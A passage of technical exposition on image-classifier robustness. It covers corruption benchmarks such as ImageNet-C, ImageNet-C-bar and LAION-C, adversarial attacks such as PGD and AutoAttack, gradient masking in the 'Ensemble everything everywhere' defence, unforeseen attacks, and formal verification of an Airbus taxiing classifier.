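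An augmentation method produces many different changes, and a simple comparison would use the distance between their average and the average of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues found that this distance predicts errors badly. In one experiment they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested on impulse noise. As they lowered the share of noise in the mixture, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero. A network apparently needs only a few similar examples. They therefore use the minimal sample distance, which looks for the single closest change in a large sample $A$ of augmentations:

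$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert \phi(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[\phi(c)]\big\rVert .$$

Suppose the space has two dimensions, the corruption's average is at (4, 0), and the augmentations' average is at (0, 0). The distance between the averages is 4. If one sampled augmentation lands at (3.5, 0), the minimal sample distance is only 0.5.

Mintun and colleagues trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine common image augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, the rank correlation between the minimal sample distance and the error was above 0.6, so networks tended to make fewer errors on corruptions that resembled their training augmentations. The measure worked badly for brightness, possibly because photographs already vary so much in brightness.

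### New corruptions of equal difficulty

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different from those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new ones, including warps, blurs, colour distortions, noise and patterns that obscure part of the image. They kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space and called the result ImageNet-C-bar. They fixed the selection procedure before looking at how the augmentation methods performed. They set the severities so that a network with default training made about as many errors on the new collection as on the old one, because otherwise a worse score could simply have meant a harder test.

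The table gives plain error rates for ResNet-50. The last column divides each method's improvement over the baseline on ImageNet-C-bar by its improvement on ImageNet-C.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Share of the gain that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
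| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

Every augmentation method did 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points worse on the new corruptions than on the old ones. AugMix, which mixes differently altered copies of an image, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, are nearly tied on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C-bar, AugMix is 4.2 points better than Patch Gaussian, which is only 1.1 points better than no special training. A developer choosing between them by ImageNet-C scores would have had no reason to prefer AugMix. The shares for the last three methods are rougher than the others because those networks came from earlier papers with different training settings.

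Mintun and colleagues also tested five strong networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation. Three did better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the other two did worse by 0.1 and 1.1 points. This supports their explanation that networks trained with augmentation do worse on ImageNet-C-bar because their augmentations more closely resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

### How a public suite can raise scores faster than robustness

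Suppose a research group tries twenty augmentation methods and publishes the one with the best ImageNet-C score. A method can score well because it makes the network more robust in general or because its augmented images happen to resemble the benchmark's 15 corruptions, and choosing by score favors both. Only general robustness helps on a new corruption, so the published method will on average do worse there than its score suggests, even if nobody trained on the test corruptions. The resemblance can grow as other groups build on that method. Mintun and colleagues showed the resemblance, but they did not trace how the methods were developed, so their results don't establish how much of it came from this selection.

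Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to a training set and corruptions to a test set. In this comparison, ImageNet-C is a test set with 15 examples. They recommend holding back some types of corruption that differ visibly from those developers use while designing a method. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied extra corruptions for development, one for each group, but Mintun and colleagues consider these too similar to the main 15 for this purpose.

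Augmentation still helps on unfamiliar corruptions, though less than on the standard ones. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers error by 17.1 points on ImageNet-C and by 9.4 points on corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C. On the CIFAR-10 versions of the two collections, AugMix cuts error from 27.0% to 11.1% on the original corruptions and from 27.1% to 16.0% on the new ones, so about 70% of its gain carries over. Methods that produce a wide variety of images generally kept more of their gains, perhaps because a broad mixture is more likely to contain something similar to a new corruption.

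How much a method's gains carry over to new corruptions still depends on which ones the tester picks, so no single percentage describes how well it handles unfamiliar corruptions. If ImageNet-C-bar left out two of its ten types, a form of noise and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment's error would be 57.3% and Patch Gaussian's 57.2%, against 57.4% for the baseline. AugMix's error would still be about three points below the baseline. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers error by 31 points on one of the new types but by little more than two on another.

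The same pattern still appears in recent work. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that keeps the parts of a network's first stage whose output changes least under corruption. The method lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C in all eleven set-ups tested on the full ImageNet, but in four of them the result on ImageNet-C-bar became slightly worse. For example, adding it to AugMix improved the ImageNet-C result from 72.8 to 68.1 but worsened the ImageNet-C-bar result from 74.8 to 75.4. With ConvNeXt-base, a more modern network, both results improved by about three points.

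Yang and colleagues also tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Across six designs, the method raised the overlap between predicted and true regions by an average of 4.1 points on artificially corrupted street images, but by only 0.9 points on photographs of real fog, night, rain and snow. One design, Mask2Former, gained 6.3 points on the artificial images but lost 0.2 on the real ones. The two sets contain different conditions (night, for example, is not among the 15 artificial corruptions), so the difference doesn't measure the realism of artificial fog alone.

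### Networks that have already seen the corruptions

Today's large vision models learn from hundreds of millions of web images, many of which are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found images with corruptions like ImageNet-C's in LAION, a widely used collection of web images. ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests how a model trained on such data handles unfamiliar conditions, even if nobody tuned the model to the benchmark. *LAION-C* also reports that recent models' scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C had levelled off and barely differed from one model to another.

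They designed six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web and tested 58 models on them. In one distortion, small pictures of other things replace the tiles of the image; in another, bent vertical lines replace its details. One very large vision transformer had 99.8% accuracy on clean images in the 16-class task. Its accuracy on the new distortions was:

| Distortion | Before training on the distortions | After |
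|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |

Unlike Mintun and colleagues, Li and colleagues did not match the difficulty of the two collections. They set the highest intensity so that people or a standard model would do no better than guessing, so low scores are partly built in. But as the last column shows, training on the distortions raised average accuracy from 57% to 88%. The images therefore still contained enough information to get most answers right, and the model had been failing largely because it had not been trained on such images.

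In a laboratory experiment with 19 participants, the best models matched or beat the best human on most of the distortions. Li and colleagues conclude that the leading models have become better at handling unexpected images and have not just seen more of the old corruptions. Their results suggest that not every rise in ImageNet-C scores is overfitting, but also that a high score does not prove a model can cope with anything new.

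Smaller models could still improve a lot on the older benchmarks. In tests by Yang and colleagues, ConvNeXt-base reaches 84.0% accuracy on clean ImageNet images but has an mCE of 53.6 on ImageNet-C, which means it makes more than half as many errors as AlexNet under corruption.

### Nine common changes on six foundation models

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four CLIP models from OpenAI and two DINOv2 models from Meta. Both families date from before 2024, but developers still build on them. Liu and colleagues altered images in nine ways, each over a range they considered realistic: JPEG compression, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, elastic distortion, fog, frost, Gaussian noise and glass blur.

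They measured how far a model's representation of an image moves as the setting varies. One measure takes the two most different representations among all settings $k$ and uses the angle between them:

$$R_{\cos}=\tfrac12\Big(1-\min_{k_1,k_2}\cos\big(h(T_{k_1}(x)),h(T_{k_2}(x))\big)\Big).$$

A second measure, which Liu and colleagues call DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the representations. Both measures are 0 if the representation never moves. If three representations lie evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the first measure gives 0.75 and the second gives 1, the value they want for representations scattered evenly in all directions. Both measures depend on the extremes, so neither can fall when the range of settings grows. In practice, they tried five evenly spaced settings for each change, and settings in between could move the representation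 further.

No model was stable under all nine changes. Vision transformers were more stable than ResNets of similar size. Larger DINOv2 models were more stable than smaller ones, but larger CLIP models were mostly less stable. Neither DINOv2 nor CLIP was consistently more stable than the other. The large DINOv2 model shifted less than the corresponding CLIP model under JPEG compression (0.038 against 0.084) but more under defocus blur (0.146 against 0.108).

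The effect on accuracy was moderate. A CLIP classifier with 68.4% accuracy on clean ImageNet images lost an average of 4.5 points over the nine changes, ranging from 1.1 under contrast changes to 9.4 under glass blur. A classifier built on the largest DINOv2 model started at 86.6% and lost an average of 1.9 points, ranging from 0.2 to 4.4. Losses were larger on photographs of food, where frost lowered the CLIP classifier's accuracy by 12.7 points. These figures are averages over the settings, not worst-case accuracies. Changes that scored higher on the measures of movement also tended to reduce accuracy more, with correlations of about 0.9.

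As a remedy, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model with two goals. The first was to pull the representation of a changed image towards that of the original, and the second was to keep the representation of the original where it was before fine-tuning. Without the second goal, the radius shrank to 0.01 but accuracy fell to 0.16%, close to guessing among 1,000 classes, presumably because a model can satisfy the first goal by treating all images alike. With equal weight on both goals, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy was 68.0%, almost unchanged. The default change in these experiments was JPEG compression, so the improvement applies to a change the model was trained on. The results of Mintun and colleagues suggest that whether it would also help with frost or glass blur depends on how similarly the model represents those changes and JPEG compression.

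### Searching for the worst fog and snow

ImageNet-C generates its fog at random. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) searched for the most harmful fog. They used the same kind of fog generator but adjusted its parameters by gradient search for each image and network. For snow, the search adjusted the brightness and direction of the flakes.

Kang and colleagues report that random fog and snow had little effect on the classifiers, while versions found by search caused high-confidence errors. Light snow with well-chosen flakes did more harm than heavy random snow. Severity in ImageNet-C measures how much snow there is, so it can be a poor guide to how harmful a particular snowfall is.

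A single score summarises the results for six adversarial changes, including fog, snow and JPEG compression. A score of 100 means a network is as accurate on each change as a network trained against it. A standard network with 86.7% accuracy on clean images scored 14, and the best network adversarially trained against small pixel changes scored about 51. Strengthening one common form of this training raised the score on the pixel changes from 83 to 88 but lowered the score on the six other changes from 42 to 32.

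These figures can't be compared directly with an mCE, because the networks, classes and scales differ. Fog is ResNet-50's second-mildest corruption in ImageNet-C, and a reader could not tell from that result that a harmful fog pattern might exist. But Kang and colleagues compare random and searched weather mainly through example images and do not give matched accuracies for the two, so the size of the gap for fog remains unknown. The search is also far less constrained than real weather, because it can place each wisp of fog where it most disrupts the network's classification.

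Testers could use ImageNet-C to measure a limited form of worst-case accuracy, without searching for the worst corruptions, by counting a photograph as correct only if the network classifies all its corrupted versions correctly, perhaps leaving out severity 5. The mCE is calculated from the same classifications but doesn't show how many photographs meet this standard.

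## Pixel changes: random noise, standard attacks and adaptive attacks

Programs that generate fog or snow restrict an attacker to images that look like weather, but in an epsilon-ball the attacker may change every pixel separately. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 values to change, three for each pixel. With so many values, random noise rarely does much harm, yet a search finds tiny harmful changes for most images. A weak search can miss these changes and make a fragile network look robust.

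### How large random noise must be to cause an error

Suppose a classifier is right on an image $x$, and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance $r$ from $x$. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all $n$ values in the image. Let $w$ be the unit vector pointing from $x$ to the nearest point on the boundary. A change $\delta$ causes an error if it moves the image at least $r$ in that direction, that is, if $w\cdot\delta\ge r$. An attacker who knows $w$ therefore needs a change of length only $r$.

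A tester who adds Gaussian noise draws a separate random number for each value, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The part of this noise that moves the image towards the wall is $w\cdot\delta=\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. A sum of independent normal variables is normal, and this one has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2=\sigma^2$. The chance of an error is therefore

$$\Pr[\text{error}]=\Pr[w\cdot\delta\ge r]=\Phi(-r/\sigma),$$

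where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

The number of pixels does not appear in this formula, but it does affect how long the noise is. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $n$ values has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt n$. An error rate of 1% requires $r/\sigma=2.326$, so the noise is longer than $r$ by a factor of

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt n}{r}=\frac{\sqrt{150{,}528}}{2.326}\approx 167.$$

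| Length of the random noise, as a multiple of $r$ | Share of noisy copies misclassified |
|---|---|
| 1 | less than 1 in $10^{32{,}000}$ |
| 50 | about 4 in $10^{15}$ |
| 100 | about 1 in 19,000 |
| 167 | 1% |
| 300 | about 10% |

Almost all of the noise runs parallel to the decision boundary and brings the image no closer to it. The effect is weaker in smaller images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* gives the example of CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each. If noise with $\sigma=0.1$ causes errors 1% of the time, the boundary is 0.23 from the image, while the noise has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times as much. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17 and would usually fall short of the boundary.

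Random noise also moves the image much less than a chosen change does when the limit is on each pixel value instead of the total length of the change. Suppose all $n$ values matter equally to the classifier, so that each $w_i$ is $1/\sqrt n$ or $-1/\sqrt n$. Changing every value by $\epsilon$ in the right direction moves the image $\epsilon\sqrt n$, or 388 times $\epsilon$, towards the decision boundary. If the direction of each change is random, the changes mostly cancel, and the image typically moves only about $\epsilon$ towards or away from the boundary.

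### Noise errors and attacks on real networks

A neural network's boundary is not flat, so the formula has to be tested on real networks. For each test image, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* measured the $\sigma$ at which a network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies, and then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. It tested ordinary networks, networks trained on noisy images and, for CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network. Most images lay close to the line that the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors somewhat further from the images than its noise results implied. We should therefore expect tiny harmful changes to exist for a network that makes even a few errors under heavy noise, without assuming that its boundary has a strange shape.

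The formula can be very inaccurate for a single image. An ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of one panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

The paper also uses a theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for boundaries of any shape. If a network misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within

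$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, and every other shape does the same or worse. With 1% errors the limit is 2.33$\sigma$. To raise it to 4$\sigma$, a developer would have to cut the error rate to about 1 in 32,000. The five networks in the study were already close to the limit, so they could gain much distance only by making far fewer errors in noise. The theorem concerns distances from noisy images, though, and says nothing directly about the distance from the original.

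Despite this link, a model can score well on common corruptions and still resist attacks poorly, as *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026) shows. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and forced the information through a narrow layer of 2 to 10 dimensions just before the final answer. They then measured accuracy on unchanged images, on 15 common corruptions and under projected gradient descent with $\epsilon=2/255$, which means no colour value may move by more than 2 on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

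| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Unchanged | Common corruptions | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Accuracy on corrupted images stayed between 85% and 87% of accuracy on unchanged images. Corruption accuracy rose by 27 points from the first row to the last, so a developer who followed only those scores would have seen steady progress. Over the same rows, accuracy under attack rose by about 2 points.

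The two studies are compatible because, under the formula, a large drop in the error rate under noise corresponds to only a small increase in the distance to the boundary. Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% moves a flat boundary from 1.28$\sigma$ to 1.64$\sigma$ away, an increase of 28%. The distance was a tiny fraction of the noise's length before this increase, and it still is afterward.

Stevinson and colleagues attribute part of the vulnerability to superposition, which occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions representing different features then overlap, so a change along one also affects the others. The evidence is strong in a small artificial task. None of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded when the network had as many dimensions as classes, but accuracy under attack fell to 11% with two dimensions for eight classes. The evidence is less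 clear for images, where giving the final layer as many dimensions as classes barely improved accuracy under attack, so compression in that layer can't be the main cause there. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

The attack in these experiments repeats a single step. If $x^{(t)}$ is the changed image after $t$ steps, the next one is

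$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, the sign of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the harmful direction for each colour value, and $\Pi$ moves any value outside the epsilon-ball back to its edge. With $\epsilon=8/255$, a colour value that starts at 100 can range from 92 to 108. If a step of 2 would take it from 107 to 109, $\Pi$ sets it to 108.

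The attacker must choose the step size, the number of steps, the loss and the number of random starts, and poor choices make the measured accuracy too high. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to remove most of these choices. It runs four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, called APGD, that adjust the step size automatically. The third looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the decision boundary, and the fourth changes random square patches without using gradients. AutoAttack became the standard test on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences.

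Kang and colleagues applied plain projected gradient descent and the two APGD attacks to the same two ImageNet networks, a ResNet-50 with adversarial training at $\epsilon=8/255$ and the large DINOv2 model, which had no adversarial training.

| Attack | ResNet-50, $\epsilon$ = 2, 4 and 8 (/255) | DINOv2, $\epsilon$ = 2, 4 and 8 (/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 46.8%, 38.9%, 23.9% | 16.7%, 15.3%, 14.4% |
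| APGD | 46.2%, 37.9%, 22.6% | 1.0%, 0.8%, 0.7% |
| APGD, plus its targeted version | 43.6%, 33.8%, 18.4% | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.0% |

The better search lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 3 to 6 points and DINOv2's to zero. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, DINOv2 fell from 42.3% to zero at the smallest $\epsilon$. The results in the first row were already suspicious, because DINOv2's accuracy fell by only 2 points when $\epsilon$ quadrupled, although the larger ball contains every image in the smaller one and vastly more. A result that hardly depends on $\epsilon$ suggests that the attack is failing for some reason other than too small an $\epsilon$.

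### How gradient masking hides failures

Gradient masking, which makes gradients a poor guide to harmful changes, can arise from arithmetic alone. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". The usual loss is $\log(1+e^{-2})\approx0.13$, and an attacker can use its gradient to raise the dog score. If all scores are multiplied by 100, the loss becomes $\log(1+e^{-200})$, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds both the loss and its gradient to zero. The network still gives every image the same label as before, so the same harmful images exist. But projected gradient descent doesn't move from its starting point, and the tester records a success for the defence.

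Randomness can have a similar effect. If a defence adds fresh noise to the image each time it runs, the gradient changes between runs and the attacker's successive steps partly cancel. Attackers usually counter this with expectation over transformation, in which they compute the gradient for many random draws and follow the average.

Testing a defence on images with random noise takes little compute and needs no gradients. A defence that moves the decision boundary farther from the images should also reduce errors under random noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that this test distinguishes successful defences from those that only make gradients vanish.

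### The design of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) shows how convincing a masked result can look. It is a classifier that combines many views of an image with many predictions about it. The classifier first copies the input several times, shrinks each copy to a different resolution, adds random noise, enlarges it again and adds more noise. It also randomly shifts each copy's position, contrast and colour. The network receives the whole stack of copies at once.

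Most networks give an answer only at their last layer. This defence adds small classifiers that produce answers at several earlier layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that an attack on the full classifier does not fully mislead these earlier layers. If an attacker alters a picture of a dog until the network calls it a car, the classifiers at earlier layers may still label it a dog.

A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest resulting score across the layers and returns a middle-ranking value, which is the third highest in the released code. In an invented example with three layers, an attacker has taken over the last layer and the rule returns the second-highest value.

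| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Layer 3, under attack | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Average of the layers | 3.7 | 3 | 5 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The average gives "car" because one layer outweighs the other two, but CrossMax gives "cat" because one layer's very high confidence can't determine the result on its own.

But the same feature makes the rule hard to attack using gradients. In the example, small changes to any of layer 3's scores don't change the CrossMax output, so the gradient through that layer is zero. An attacker who follows gradients learns nothing about a third of the network, even though larger changes there could affect the output.

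Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, under AutoAttack with $\epsilon=8/255$. They used no adversarial training and no extra data. The defence also took little computation, since it needs only one pass through the network. When an attacker used its gradients to push a blank image towards "cat", cat-like shapes appeared. Earlier researchers had seen this in networks that really were robust, which gave further reason for confidence in the defence. It also suggested that the attacks were working properly.

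### Two checks and a stronger attack

Earlier work had also given reasons for caution. The 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients and the 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues had each used adaptive attacks to break a series of published defences. The 2020 paper found little robustness in ME-Net, another defence with interpretable gradients. Two groups examined the new defence at the same time and reported their work together in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024). They argue that existing checks would have revealed the problem before anyone built a new attack.

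One check is to plot the loss around an image. Zhang and colleagues computed the loss across a plane defined by two directions, one towards a known harmful image and a random one at right angles to it. The surface was full of tall spikes, where a gradient search soon gets stuck. When they held the defence's randomness fixed, the surface became much smoother, though a substantial dip remained. Averaging over many random draws smoothed the surface on a large scale but left small spikes.

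The other check, a method by Zimmermann and colleagues, tests the attack itself. The tester replaces the network's last layer and trains the new one so that every image is guaranteed to have a slightly altered version that the network misclassifies. An adequate attack must therefore succeed every time, but the attack from the original evaluation succeeded in only 60% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the defence with its released code and attacked it in stages. They used 100 test images and averaged each result over ten runs because the defence is randomised.

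| Attack, $\epsilon=8/255$ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, aimed at a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Separate attack based on APGD | 13.8% | 15.9% |
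| Better of the two final attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single gain on CIFAR-10, 21 points, came from leaving CrossMax out of the search. The attackers built a copy of the defence that averages the layers' scores instead, found images that fooled this copy, and tested them on the real defence with CrossMax in place. This is legitimate because an attack may use any means to find an image, as long as the final image stays within the epsilon-ball and fools the original system.

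A standard test thus overstated accuracy by about 51 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100. With 100 images, chance could account for a few points of each gap. The two final attacks were built differently and came within 3 points of each other, so it is less likely that either succeeded by accident. Both results are upper estimates, since a better search might lower them. They also do not apply directly to the strongest models in the original paper, for which no code or weights were public. Those models may keep a little more accuracy, but they use the same CrossMax rule and randomness.

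An attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is if it changes images by more than the permitted amount. The first version of the evaluation ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's changes from the previous one's output, so the changes added up to as much as ten times the permitted size. Fort found the mistake. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program then tests those files against the original defence.

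The episode also shows the limits of AutoAttack. Its APGD attacks lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose answers are not random, only slightly more than plain projected gradient descent did. But when a defence was random and combined its layers by an unusual rule, AutoAttack found harmful changes for barely half of the CIFAR-100 images, while the adapted attack found them for more than 85%. Zhang and colleagues needed no new technique for the adapted attack. They think the remaining problem is how defences are tested, and that anyone who proposes a defence should try every known way to break it before claiming that it works.

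### Attacks that the training did not include

Adversarial training is the main exception to this record of broken defences. Zhang and colleagues list only two others, and both come with guarantees. Certified training relies on formal proofs like those examined for the aircraft taxiing classifier, and randomised smoothing takes a vote over perhaps a thousand noisy copies of the image. But adversarial training usually covers only one family of perturbations, and it did little to protect against rotations and shifts.

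Kang and colleagues later expanded their collection of adversarial changes, called ImageNet-UA, to nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Like the searched fog and snow, each uses projected gradient descent to adjust a program's settings. One attack overlays rings like wood grain, and the search determines where they are strong or weak. The main score is the average accuracy over eight attacks: wood grain, coloured glitches, JPEG compression, striped noise, coloured polygons, pixelation, warping and snow. Developers are not allowed to train on these eight. People recognised 91.2% of the altered images, compared with 95.4% of the originals.

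| Network | Unchanged | Epsilon-ball, 4/255 | Eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ConvNeXt-base, adversarial training | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| Vision transformer, adversarial training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, standard | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2, large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

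The adversarially trained ResNet-50 correctly classifies 38.9% of images under the attack it was trained against and 10.0% under attacks it wasn't trained against. Some of this drop may occur because the unfamiliar attacks are also harsher. But earlier scores from Kang and colleagues, which adjust for each attack's difficulty, also showed a large gap, so unfamiliarity accounts for a good part of the drop.

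The protection also varies widely between attacks. With adversarial training, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 6.3% to 23.9% under wood grain and from 0.1% to 15.6% under snow, but only from 0.9% to 1.2% under striped noise. A network trained within a limit on Euclidean distance scored 39.7% under JPEG compression, compared with 6.9% for the one trained within the epsilon-ball. It also had a better overall score on unforeseen attacks, 13.9%, despite scoring lower within the epsilon-ball. A developer who chose between the two networks by their epsilon-ball results would therefore have picked the one that does worse overall on unforeseen attacks.

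DINOv2 has the highest score in the last column, 27.7%, without adversarial training, but that score may reflect a weak search for attacks. The unforeseen attacks all search by projected gradient descent. In the epsilon-ball, DINOv2 kept 15.3% accuracy against that method but none against a better search. The 27.7% is therefore uncertain evidence that general progress in computer vision brings robustness of its own.

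### Random and optimised versions of the same change

The newer ImageNet-UA results also include matched figures for random and optimised weather, which the earlier version lacked. On 1,000 test images, ResNet-50 correctly classified 75.2% of the originals, 74.8% of the copies with random snow and 3.1% of those with optimised snow. For JPEG compression, accuracy fell from 74.3% with random settings to zero with optimised ones. Random coloured polygons reduced accuracy almost as much as optimised ones, to 6.3% compared with 4.3%.

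Gradient search is essential to these attacks. When Kang and colleagues replaced it with 1,000 random tries per image, average accuracy was 74.1% instead of 7.2%. For rotations and shifts, which have only three settings, random tries lowered accuracy more than gradient search did. Snow and compression have far too many settings for random tries to cover.

The choice between random and optimised versions can even reverse the ranking of networks, as it did for several forms of training on ResNet-50:

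| Training | ImageNet-C error (mCE, lower is better) | Eight changes, random | Eight changes, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial, epsilon-ball | 85.1 | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean distance | 89.0 | 43.2% | 13.9% |

The adversarially trained networks rank last on ImageNet-C and on random changes, but first on optimised ones. Their poor results on random changes stem largely from lower accuracy on unchanged images, because all five networks kept a similar share of that accuracy, roughly three quarters or a little more. ImageNet-C scores would be a good reason to choose DeepAugment for a camera that faces ordinary bad weather and no attacker, but they would mislead someone who expects an attacker.

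### What adversarial training achieves

Adversarial training improves robustness to the kind of attack used in training, even if the model does poorly on unforeseen attacks. The gains remained under a stronger search for attacks. Under the two APGD attacks at $\epsilon=4/255$, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifies 33.8% of images correctly, while the standard one classifies none correctly. No defence that relies on gradient masking has a comparable record. DINOv2, whose robustness was accidental, fell to zero accuracy under the same attacks.

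Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on unchanged images by 22 points, but the drop is smaller for newer networks. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base is 76.1% accurate on unchanged images, compared with 83.8% for a standard ConvNeXt of the same size. Under the unforeseen attacks, the adversarially trained model is 22.3% accurate, compared with 9.7% for the standard one, so some of the protection carries over to changes not included in training.

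Developers can extend it by combining methods. On CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues combined adversarial training at $\epsilon=4/255$ with PixMix, a form of data augmentation that blends photographs with complex patterns. Accuracy rose from 37.3% to 45.1% under unforeseen attacks and from 89.3% to 91.4% on unchanged images. PixMix without adversarial training reached only 15.0% under the same attacks. Another method, which learns to generate its own harmful noise and trains against several distance limits at once, reached 51.1%. Even with these gains, the networks fail on about half of the attacked images, most of which people can still recognize.

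## An aircraft taxiing classifier: what could be proved

When an attack fails, a stronger one may still succeed, as the history of "Ensemble everything everywhere" showed. A formal proof rules this out for the image and the family of changes it covers. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues sought such proofs for an Airbus prototype meant to help pilots during taxiing (*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, 2024). They could prove the classifier robust to brightness shifts for almost every image, but to pixel noise of the same size for almost none.

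### The classifier and the three properties

Airbus had collected video on 400 flights. Elboher and colleagues took greyscale images of objects filmed from taxiing aircraft and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. A network of roughly 8,000 neurons sorts them into four classes: aircraft, vehicle, person and "negative" (no object). It classifies 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%). Airbus does not plan to use this network in its products and is developing more robust ones.

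For each correctly classified image, the question was whether any change within a stated limit could produce a wrong label. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, the three kinds of change are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{brightness:}\quad & x_i' = x_i + b, && |b|\le\beta,\\
\text{contrast:}\quad & x_i' = \mu + c\,(x_i-\mu), && |c-1|\le\gamma,\\
\text{noise:}\quad & x_i' = x_i + e_i, && |e_i|\le\epsilon.
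\end{aligned}$$

The brightness shift $b$ is the same for all pixels, but the noise $e_i$ can vary between pixels. Changing the contrast stretches or shrinks each pixel's distance from a fixed grey value, $\mu=0.2585$.

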